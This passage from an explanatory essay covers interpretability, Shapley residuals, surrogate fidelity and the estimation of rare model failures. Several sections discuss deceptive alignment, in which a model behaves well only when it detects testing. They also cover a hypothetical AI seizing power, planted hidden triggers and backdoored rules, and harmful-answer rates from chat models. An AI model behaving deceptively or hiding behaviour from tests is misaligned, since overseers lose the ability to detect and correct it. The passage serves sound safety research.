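Unnamed features can also vary together with named ones. Suppose an analyst wants to know how the bank's model would treat an applicant with smaller debts. If an unnamed feature usually falls when debts fall, changing the debts while holding that feature fixed gives the wrong answer. Marcou and colleagues build models that learn this relationship, so that correcting a named concept also updates the unnamed part.

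### What a single number per feature leaves out

Shapley values divide a prediction among its features. They always add up to the right total but can still leave part of the model's behavior unexplained, and *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) measures that part. One of its examples is an imaginary college that admits students based only on gender and department. Gender, g, is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else. Department, d, is 1 or −1.

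score = g + d − 2gd

The college admits applicants with a score above 0. A woman applying to department 1 scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the college rejects her. A man applying to the same department scores 2 and gets in.

We assume that g and d are independent and each average 0. If we know nothing about the woman, her expected score is 0. Learning her gender first raises it to 1. But if we already know her department, her expected score is 1, and learning her gender lowers it to 0. Gender's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, +1 and −1, which is 0. Department's Shapley value is also 0, so anyone who read only the Shapley values would miss the discrimination.

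Each feature has a Shapley residual, which is a list of numbers. To compute it, we list the feature's effect in every context, meaning every set of other features that we might already know, and subtract the part that the Shapley value is based on. The greater the residual's length as a vector, the more the feature's effect depends on context. With two features, this length is half the difference between the feature's two effects, which here is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1. If a feature has the same effect in every context, its residual is 0.

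Residuals for sets of features can show which features interact. In the formula x₁ + 2x₂x₃, if the three features are independent, average 0, and equal 1 in the case being explained, each has a Shapley value of 1. But a small increase in x₂ changes the output twice as much as the same increase in x₁. The residual is 0 for x₁ and nonzero for x₂ and x₃ alone. It is 0 for x₂ and x₃ as a pair, so they interact only with each other.

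Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a decision tree trained on real data to predict whether an office is occupied. For one light level and hour, knowing the light level raised the predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.40 if the hour was unknown, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour was known. The Shapley value for light was therefore about −0.04, which makes an important feature look irrelevant.

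A large residual is a sign that features interact, but it doesn't show how. For some versions of Shapley values, it can also come from correlations in the data. If two features have a correlation of α, both equal 1, and the model computes x₁ + 3x₂, these versions assign them values of 1 + α and 3 − α. The residual then grows with α even though the model contains no interaction. Computing the residuals exactly is practical only up to about 20 to 30 features, because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. The researchers didn't test whether the residuals help people make better decisions.

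### Does the residual make the model more accurate?

A predictable residual can still be harmful. The bank's model may depart from the rules because it has learned something true about borrowers or a quirk of its training data. To tell which, we have to compare the model's decisions with real outcomes, because the residual doesn't measure them.

Psychologists who study human judgment have an equation for this. It comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person judges something they can't observe, such as whether a borrower will repay, from facts they can observe, called cues. We fit one linear formula to the outcomes and another to the person's judgments, using the same cues. Then:

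accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- Accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them, so it measures how predictable the outcomes are from the cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the judgments and the formula fitted to them, so it measures how well a linear formula explains the judge.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the judge weighs the cues in the way that best predicts the outcomes.
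- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if the judge tends to go above their own formula when the outcome also turns out higher than the cues suggest.

The first term is the accuracy that comes from the explained part of the judgments, and the second is the accuracy from the residual. If G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.9 and C = 0.4, the first term is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567 and the second is 0.4 × √0.51 × √0.19 ≈ 0.125, so accuracy is about 0.69. The formula leaves 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance in the judgments unexplained, and this residual accounts for 0.125 / 0.69, or about 18%, of the accuracy.

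If C were 0, the same residual would be noise with respect to the outcome, and accuracy would be 0.567. If C were −0.4, the residual would lower accuracy to about 0.44. The residual is 19% in all three cases, so we can't tell from its size alone whether it is useful.

The equation also gives the accuracy we would get by replacing the judge with the formula. The formula is perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1, the second term disappears, and accuracy becomes G·Re = 0.63. That is lower than the judge's accuracy of 0.69 when C is 0.4, but higher than the judge's 0.567 when C is 0. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.20.

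### Replacing human judges with formulas

Formulas usually do at least as well as the people they imitate. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. Average accuracy was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for the formulas. The average C was only 0.05, so the residuals contributed little to accuracy. Many laboratory studies didn't report C, however, and the researchers set it to 0 for those studies, so this average is partly an assumption. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

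*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) analyzed only tasks that resembled real decisions and gave the judges no feedback. Across the 52 tasks, replacing a judge with a formula increased accuracy by 0.07 on average. The paper reports that the formula did better in 42 tasks, but in its rounded results the formula is ahead in 35, level in six and behind in 11. Two of the studies involved bank loan officers. In one, replacing 43 officers with formulas improved predictions of bankruptcy by 0.03. In the other, three experienced officers judged whether firms could repay a loan, and the gain was 0.09 for large firms and 0.02 for small ones.

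Experts benefited less than novices, with an average gain of 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10) compared with 0.12. One possible reason is that experts' residuals contain more real information. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the average C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. C was also higher when people had to find or estimate the cues themselves, perhaps because they used information that the researchers hadn't recorded.

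Both analyses calculate the formula's accuracy from the equation, and the formula was usually fitted to the same judgments. Karelaia and Hogarth note that only a test on new cases can properly show how well a formula would do.

The results may not carry over to AI models, because much of a person's residual is inconsistency. A tired loan officer may treat two identical applications differently, and a formula averages this out. The bank's model doesn't have this inconsistency. Its residual comes from facts the formula omits or from nonlinear uses of the facts it includes, and either could be informative or a quirk of the training data. An analyst therefore can't assume that replacing the model with its surrogate would improve accuracy, and has to estimate C for that model.

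To judge whether the model was right to depart from the rules, the bank needs to know who repaid, and it knows this for only some applicants. The model approved 250 people whom the rules would have refused, and the bank can check how many of them repaid. If 95% did and the bank needs 90% to break even, those approvals were profitable. But the bank never lent to the 250 people whom the model refused and the rules would have approved, so it can't tell whether they would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of such applicants and accepting some losses.

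Even a residual that improves accuracy may be unacceptable. If the model does better than the rules because it infers applicants' religion from their postcodes, C will be positive, but the bank may still have a legal problem.

### Where the misses fall

Suppose 150 of the 500 misses fall on a group of 1,000 applicants, such as people who recently moved to the country. The rules mispredict the model's decision for 15% of this group, compared with 3.9% of the other 9,000 applicants. If the misses were spread at random, the group would have about 50, and between 37 and 63 of them 95% of the time, so 150 is far too many to be due to chance.

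A difference in miss rates doesn't show who benefits. If the 150 misses are all people whom the model refuses and the rules would approve, the rules overstate the group's approval rate by 15 percentage points. If the misses are split evenly between wrong approvals and wrong refusals, the rules get the approval rate exactly right but are just as unreliable for individuals. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that, in general, the error in the gap between two groups' approval rates equals the difference between their average signed errors, where wrong approvals and wrong refusals cancel out. An auditor should therefore report both the miss rate and the direction of the misses for each group.

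They also measured how fidelity varies between groups in practice. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions (simple linear classifiers) on four datasets, then explained each model with LIME, SHAP (a Shapley-value method), a small decision tree, and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. They built and tested these surrogates on people whose data hadn't been used to train the models. The table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average for the neural networks.

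| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | Decision tree | GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Defendant reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The gaps were large for two datasets and small for the others. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its contributions then add up to the model's output for everyone. When the researchers limited the explanations to fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. A shorter explanation may therefore be easier to read but less reliable for some groups than for others.

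An explanation can be least faithful for the majority group. LIME's fidelity for the income network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the worse group was only 6.9 points below average. That group must therefore contain about two-thirds of the people, which pulls the average towards it.

The size of the fidelity gap between groups also depends on the measure. When a decision tree imitated the logistic regression for intensive care, its fidelity differed between the sexes by 1.2 points in accuracy but 8.1 points in AUC. Accuracy can look good for both groups when deaths are rare.

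Balagopalan and colleagues tried several ways to shrink the gaps. Giving extra weight to cases that a first version of LIME got wrong helped on three of the four datasets. Balancing the number of people from each group in the trees' training data mostly didn't help. Training the law school network to treat racial groups more equally cut the average gap between groups from 7.4 to 0.8 points for the decision tree, but made the network less accurate. Using only features that carried almost no information about patients' sex reduced the accuracy gaps for intensive care to between 0 and 0.6 points, so features that indirectly reveal group membership are one likely cause of the gaps.

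To estimate the consequences of fidelity gaps, the researchers simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger gaps led to larger differences in how accurately the officer judged men and women. But the simulation's assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from experiments on a different task, so it shows only how such harm could arise.

Searching for uneven misses can also produce false alarms. If the analyst checks 100 groups of 1,000 applicants and the misses are spread at random, about five groups will have fewer than 37 or more than 63 misses. Any group found this way needs a second check on new applications. An analyst who checks only familiar groups, such as sexes and races, can make the opposite mistake and overlook misses concentrated among people who applied through one branch or in the week after a software update.

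### Finding a name for the pattern

Once the analyst knows that a residual follows a pattern, the next step is to describe the pattern. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) did this for human judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. The judges jailed about 23% of them.

An algorithm that used each defendant's charge, criminal record, age, sex and mug shot predicted these decisions with an AUC of 0.780. With the mug shot alone, the AUC was 0.625. The mug shot alone therefore achieved (0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5), or about 45%, of the full algorithm's improvement over guessing. It explained about 27% of the predictable variance.

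The researchers then checked whether the algorithm's predictions just reflected known influences. They tested age, sex, race, skin tone, four facial traits from psychology research (attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness) and people's own guesses about whom the judge would jail. Together, these factors explained only 22.3% of the variation in the face-based predictions, and sex accounted for most of that. After the researchers controlled for all these factors, the face-based prediction kept almost 90% of its relationship with the judges' decisions, so it clearly reflected a pattern that nobody had named.

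To find one, they used a program that generates realistic faces:

1. The program made pairs of artificial mug shots that were as similar as possible, except that the algorithm gave one a higher chance of detention.
2. People recruited online guessed which face in each pair had the higher chance, and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from a little above 50% to nearly 70%.
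3. They described in words what distinguished the faces. Many gave the same answer, which was how well-groomed the person looked.
4. Other people rated real mug shots for this feature, and the ratings correlated with the algorithm's predictions.
5. The program made new pairs that didn't differ in grooming, and the process began again. This time the answer was how wide or heavy the face looked.

The fifth step looks for structure in what remains after the first new concept. The fourth guards against what Ludwig and Mullainathan call the Rorschach test problem, in which people read their own ideas into ambiguous images. Ludwig and Mullainathan also had outsiders name the features, so the result wouldn't depend on one research team's imagination.

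Judges jailed the least well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the most well-groomed quarter. The difference between the thinnest-faced and heaviest-faced quarters was 7 points. Both exceed the 4.8-point difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. The main findings held up in 19,009 cases that the researchers left untouched until a journal had accepted the paper.

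These are correlations, so judges might be responding to something else they notice in court that goes along with grooming. An experiment gives some evidence that the effect is causal. People playing the role of judge were more likely to jail defendants whose photographs the researchers had randomly altered to look thinner-faced or less well-groomed. But they were not real judges, and the cases were hypothetical.

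Ludwig and Mullainathan also considered whether the face helps judges identify risky defendants, which is the question C is used to answer in the lens model. They calculated how strongly the face-based prediction would have to be related to rearrest to justify the judges' apparent use of it. The required figure was 1.14, but the figure among released defendants was only 0.61. Nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have been rearrested, but the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among released defendants to bring the overall figure to 1.14. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the pattern reflects errors by the judges.

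The loan analyst could adapt the procedure by making pairs of nearly identical applications, where the rules are more likely to get one wrong than the other, and asking loan officers what differs. Language models can help with this step. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the cases where a simple model's errors are largest, summarizes what they have in common, and proposes an explanation in words with a formula to correct the errors. But reading only the errors can mislead. If 30% of the applicants the rules got wrong are under 25, this matters only if fewer than 30% of the other applicants are.

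Suppose the loan officers notice that job tenure differs within the pairs. The analyst adds a rule about it and tests all four rules on new applications. If misses fall from 500 to 400 per 10,000, the completeness score against a perfect predictor rises from 50% to 60%. The analyst can then look for a pattern in the remaining 400.

This works only for patterns that people can recognize and put into words. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure can't produce new concepts that humans don't yet understand. If the officers never learn to tell the pairs apart, or learn to but can't agree on how to describe the difference, the residual may still follow a pattern that people can't yet recognize or describe.

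## Can a small unexplained part rule out rare harmful behavior?

A small residual cannot rule out rare harmful behavior, because the residual is an average and rare cases hardly affect it. Suppose the bank's model approves anyone who names a certain defunct company as their employer, whatever their debts, and one application in a million names it. The 10,000 applications would usually include no such case, and a single one would add at most 0.01 percentage points to the 5% residual, far less than the sampling margin of ±0.4 points.

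### What a clean test can establish

If a behavior occurs on a share p of inputs, then:

chance of seeing it at least once in n tests = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs once in a million inputs, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding it, so 99 audits out of 100 would miss the defunct company. Yet a model that makes a million decisions a day would show the behavior once a day on average. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the same figures to argue that very rare failures matter for language models, which people query billions of times a day.

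The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures. At 95% confidence, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day at a million decisions a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

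The same limit applies to a residual of zero. If the analyst found better rules that matched the model on all 10,000 new applications, those rules could still mispredict up to 300 decisions a day.

These figures assume that the tests are drawn independently and at random from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and note that failures may be more common in use if it doesn't hold. If applicants learn that naming the defunct company gets a loan approved, the trigger will stop being rare and the earlier bound will no longer apply.

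The assumption also fails if a model can tell when it is being tested. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. Running more tests would not expose such a model if it could recognize them as tests.

### The dispute over "percent of loss explained"

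Researchers often grade an explanation of a network by the percentage of the network's loss it accounts for, as in causal scrubbing. AI safety researchers have debated on an online forum whether a high percentage offers any protection against a catastrophe.

The critic imagines a very capable AI that acts as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to seize power. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would then account for 100% of the loss on ordinary data but fail to predict the AI's attempts to seize power. A useful score would have to cover the dangerous inputs, and nobody knows in advance which inputs those are. The critic makes an exception for cases where people run the explanation instead of the AI, because the AI's hidden behavior then can't do any harm.

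Others reply that the score has different purposes. One is to find mechanisms. They argue that a deceptive AI would probably reason about its situation on many ordinary inputs, so an explanation of how the network's components produce 99.9% of its performance should include the component that checks for a chance to seize power. Another purpose is to notice when behavior stops following the known mechanisms, so that people can investigate. The defenders concede that the missing 0.1% could still be fatal, for example if someone had planted a hidden trigger. The critic then narrowed the original claim to say that the score isn't enough for a guarantee.

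The critic's example establishes that narrower claim. But it concerns an explanation that covers only the model's outputs, and it doesn't show how likely a real explanation is to miss a dangerous mechanism.

The reply about mechanisms works only if the hidden mechanism affects ordinary outputs. Suppose one component of the bank's model checks for the defunct company and records "no" on every ordinary application. An otherwise complete explanation that omits this component would still score 100%. Although causal scrubbing intervenes inside the network, on ordinary applications it would only replace one "no" with another. An AI that reasons about its situation before each answer is easier to catch if this reasoning changes some of its ordinary answers.

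The reply about noticing new behavior can work even if the explanation doesn't cover the rare case, but only if there is an alarm that works on individual decisions. A good average score isn't evidence that such an alarm exists.

### Can current methods find a hidden rule?

The reply about mechanisms also assumes that researchers can recover what a model has learned. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this on 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, in which they had planted known rules. They trained each version to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts, such as the car's price and color. The hidden rule was a decision tree that used one to four of those facts.

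The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their answers truthfully, a third to give false explanations that cited only irrelevant facts, and a third without any training in explaining themselves. For each model, an investigator, the language model GPT-5.1, received ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a rule to predict the answers. Another language model applied that rule to 90 further inputs. The table shows the percentage of answers that the rule predicted correctly.

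| What the investigator saw | No training in explaining | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points at 90% confidence. Asking the model was the best method when its explanations were truthful and slightly worse than useless when they were false. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model's explanations are truthful can't tell which result to expect.

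Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributes to the answer, helped in all three conditions. SAE features and circuit tracing, the technique behind attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests this is because relevance patching's scores tracked the hidden rule much more closely. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in those scores, but no more than about 2% in the SAE-based scores. The SAE-based methods mostly picked up other things, such as which facts were in the input, or nothing related to the rule at all.

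Rules with more facts were much harder to recover. With four facts and no training in explaining, every method that used a language model predicted 57% to 61% of answers correctly, while always guessing the more common answer would get 50% to 60%. Relevance patching helped the investigator identify the right facts, but ten examples were too few to work out the exact cut-offs. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 improvements and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

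The models were small and the rules artificial, and a real auditor could choose which inputs to test. But the task was easier in one respect than finding a rare trigger, because each planted rule governed every decision, so all ten examples contained evidence of it. If a rule applied to only one input in a million, ten examples would almost certainly contain no evidence of it, and neither would a tool's output on them.

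### Searching for a circuit's worst inputs

Researchers can look for an explanation's worst failures instead of averaging over them, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did for three published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. The IOI circuit picks the right name, another completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and the third predicts which parameter comes next in the description of a Python function.

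For each circuit, they took 1,000 normal prompts and 1,000 altered ones and tested all 1 million pairs. The circuit ran on the normal prompt, while the altered prompt supplied the signals for the rest of the network. They ranked the pairs by the KL divergence between the full model's probabilities and the circuit's. When the full model is nearly certain of a word, a divergence of 7 means the circuit makes that word about 1,100 times less likely than the full model does.

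Mixing prompts freely is a harsh test, because the altered prompt may describe a different object and place. A repeat of the test therefore used 1 million pairs matched as in the original studies, so an altered IOI prompt, for example, differed from the original only in its names.

| Circuit | Average, any pair | Worst, any pair | Average, matched pair | Worst, matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
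| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |

On matched pairs, the worst IOI case was about 15 standard deviations above the average, so it could hardly have been predicted from the average. The later-year circuit did much better, and its top answer was still a valid later year on each of its ten worst matched inputs.

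The inputs on which the IOI circuit failed look harmless. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and then Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model answered "Stephen", but the circuit answered "Jacob" and gave it nearly 700 times the probability of its next choice.

Seven of the ten worst-matched prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, two of the eight objects in the data. The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears. However, other objects also caused failures. Some of the divergence may also come from the replaced signals, as Geng and colleagues found in their tests of circuits.

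A million random pairs can miss the worst possible input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also prove how many samples are needed to bound a high percentile of the divergence. For example, 1,049 independent samples are enough to set an upper bound on the divergence for 99% of inputs with 95% confidence. The divergence on the other 1% can be arbitrarily larger, and that 1% could easily include a one-in-a-million trigger.

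### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A proof can cover every possible input without testing each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). They trained 151 one-layer models, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could run them all to find the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

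Each proof combines a calculation that takes a model's weights and returns a number with a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the model's accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the calculation on a particular model therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The number of arithmetic operations in the calculation measures the proof's length.

Running the model on every input proves how it behaves, but the proof is very long. An explanation shortens the proof by reducing the number of cases to check. The researchers found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can assume the worst order instead of checking every order. They also used the mathematics of attention to show that they needed to check only lists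 with at most three different numbers, because a model that gets the relevant ones right must also get the other lists right.

Simplifying the explanation weakens the proof, because the proof has to use the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out. In the table, the direct path is the route from the last number in the list to the output that bypasses the attention head.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
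|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the direct path | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Gross and colleagues measured how much a proof relies on understanding by counting the values that someone would still need to know to describe the model's behavior, assuming the explanation is right. The count fell from about a billion for the longest proof to about 16,000 for the 95.3% proof, and to between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones. They could shorten the part of the proof about copying only a little, apparently because they didn't fully understand how the model's weights do the copying.

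More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the numbers. In models where this assumption was closer to the truth, proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy.

The main obstacle is that small errors with no known pattern add up. The model calculates attention by multiplying four matrices. Replacing their product with one simple pattern causes only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they didn't know how the four small errors combined, so they had to assume the worst combination in their proof. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

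For example, suppose 100 components of the bank's model each add an error of +0.1 or −0.1 to an applicant's score. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about √100 × 0.1 = 1. In the worst case, when they all have the same sign, it is 100 × 0.1 = 10. If an applicant clears the cut-off by 5 points, these errors almost certainly won't change the decision, but a proof that allows for the worst case can't rule it out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in real networks.

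Even a successful proof of this kind guarantees only average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million lists and doesn't identify them. To rule out failures on one input in a million, the guarantee would have to exceed 99.9999%. Someone would also have to define a harmful chatbot answer as precisely as "the largest of four numbers" defines a correct one, which is much harder.

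Gross and colleagues checked their approach on another 604 models with lists of other lengths. They leave larger models and models with MLPs to future work, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that assume errors combine in a typical way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the project, has since developed such estimates for larger networks with random weights.

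### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), ARC researchers estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. They start from the known distribution of inputs and calculate how it changes at each layer. They track the activations' averages, how they vary together and, for more precision, how far their distribution differs from a bell curve.

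On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as events became rarer. The researchers hope developers can eventually train models to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. But the method's guarantees and main tests apply to networks with random weights and simple random inputs, and extending it to trained networks is an open problem.

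In 2024, Wu and Hilton posed the problem of estimating how often a small trained transformer language model would choose a particular token when reading random text. They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always return zero.

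One solution is importance sampling, which makes the rare event common in the test and then corrects the estimate to match its real frequency. Suppose the analyst builds 200 test applications, and 100 of them name the defunct company. Such applications are 500,000 times as common in the test as in real life, so each bad approval counts as 1/500,000. If the model wrongly approves 80 of the 100, the estimated rate is 80 / 500,000 / 200, or 0.8 in a million. This works well only if the analyst or a search algorithm finds the trigger first.

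The alternative is to extrapolate from activations. Wu and Hilton's version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 real activations into more than 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even if no real input in the sample did. The estimate of the token's probability is biased if the two parts, though uncorrelated, still depend on each other.

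Importance sampling did better than extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's tests, but they had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, a dangerous mistake in a safety test. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

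Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if one in ten of the activations that reach each step get past it, six steps have a combined probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did best because it erred toward overestimating, so an auditor looking for catastrophic behavior might reasonably prefer it.

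These tests all used models with four or fewer layers and concerned a single token. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as evidence to combine with other checks, not as certification.

Angell and colleagues studied complete answers from larger chat models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. They asked 313 harmful questions without tricks to get past the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful one. When it answered each question 10,000 times, 74% of the questions got at least one. An automatic judge labeled the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the questions even if none were harmful.

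One way to estimate the probability of a rare harmful answer with fewer samples is to change the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 answers per question, this method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that ordinary testing needs. But even an innocent rewording of a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

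Jones and colleagues address this variation by using a small test to forecast how likely the riskiest question in a large deployment is to produce a harmful answer. They measure this probability for each test question and extrapolate from the ten highest. In their model, the riskiest question's −log₁₀(probability) shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −log₁₀(probability) has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The method forecasts about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000, which is a chance of about 1 in 60.

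The forecasting method was tested on Claude models with questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quicker than judging whole answers. When 900 questions were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the tests, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

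This extrapolation works when the riskiest questions are more extreme versions of those in the test. It might fail when the model has a hidden trigger. For example, if the model is perfectly safe until it reads a particular password, the ten riskiest test questions contain no information about what the password does.

For a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a distribution of inputs so wide that any input the model might meet in use has at least a tiny probability. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. This probability could then be far below one in a billion, the lowest their tests covered.

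## What should happen to the individual decisions an explanation misses?

An average can hide a one-in-a-million failure, but checking each decision against the explanation sometimes exposes it. Suppose the bank runs its three rules alongside the model, and an applicant with heavy debts names the defunct company. The model approves the loan. The rules predict a refusal for anyone with such heavy debts, even though they don't mention the company, so the bank can spot the mismatch and hold the payment the first time this happens.

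However, the rules and the model disagree on 5% of applications. At a million decisions a day, that is 50,000 disagreements, and at most one or two of them involve the defunct company. The bank can't treat every disagreement as an emergency, so it needs a policy for handling them.

### Four responses to a disagreement

A disagreement is not by itself an error. The model might approve a woman with heavy debts because she has had the same job for 12 years, and people like her may usually repay. In that case the rules are wrong. (C in the lens model equation measures whether such departures improve accuracy on average.)

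The bank can respond to a disagreement in four ways:

- It can log the case and let the model's decision stand. This suits decisions that cost little to get wrong or are easy to reverse, and the log helps the analyst look for patterns later.
- It can send the case to a person. This makes sense when a mistake is expensive and the person can find out something the model doesn't know, for example by phoning the applicant's employer.
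- It can refuse to act until it has more information. This suits actions that can wait but are hard to undo, such as paying out a very large loan.
- It can let the rules decide. This suits cases where the bank must give the real reason for its decision, or where past outcomes show that the rules do at least as well as the model.

The direction of the disagreement also matters. The model refuses 250 people whom the rules would approve. If one of them asks why, the bank can't cite the rules on income, debt or missed payments, because she passes them. It has to find the real reason, review her case or approve her.

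### Hybrid models

Instead of waiting for disagreements, the bank can settle in advance which cases the rules decide. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, builds hybrid models that work this way. One set of rules catches clear positives, another catches clear negatives, and a complex model decides every case that no rule covers. The share of cases that the rules decide is the hybrid's transparency. A search algorithm adds and removes rules to minimize:

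share of wrong decisions + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × transparency

A larger θ₁ favors fewer rules, and a larger θ₂ gives the rules more cases.

Suppose the loan rules and the bank's model disagree on 70 of the 7,000 applicants with no missed payments, and on 430 of the other 3,000. If the rules decide the first group and the model decides the second, transparency is 70% and only 70 decisions change. Because the rules make the decisions in the first group, they leave no residual there, and Rudin's objection that an explanation can give the wrong reason doesn't apply. The other 3,000 decisions are as hard to explain as before.

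Wang measured the share of cases that rules could handle in place of a complex model without reducing accuracy. It was about 90% for credit card default, using three or four rules, but only 10% to 26% for readmission of patients with diabetes, depending on the complex model. These figures may be slightly too high, because Wang seems to have chosen the best settings using the same test data.

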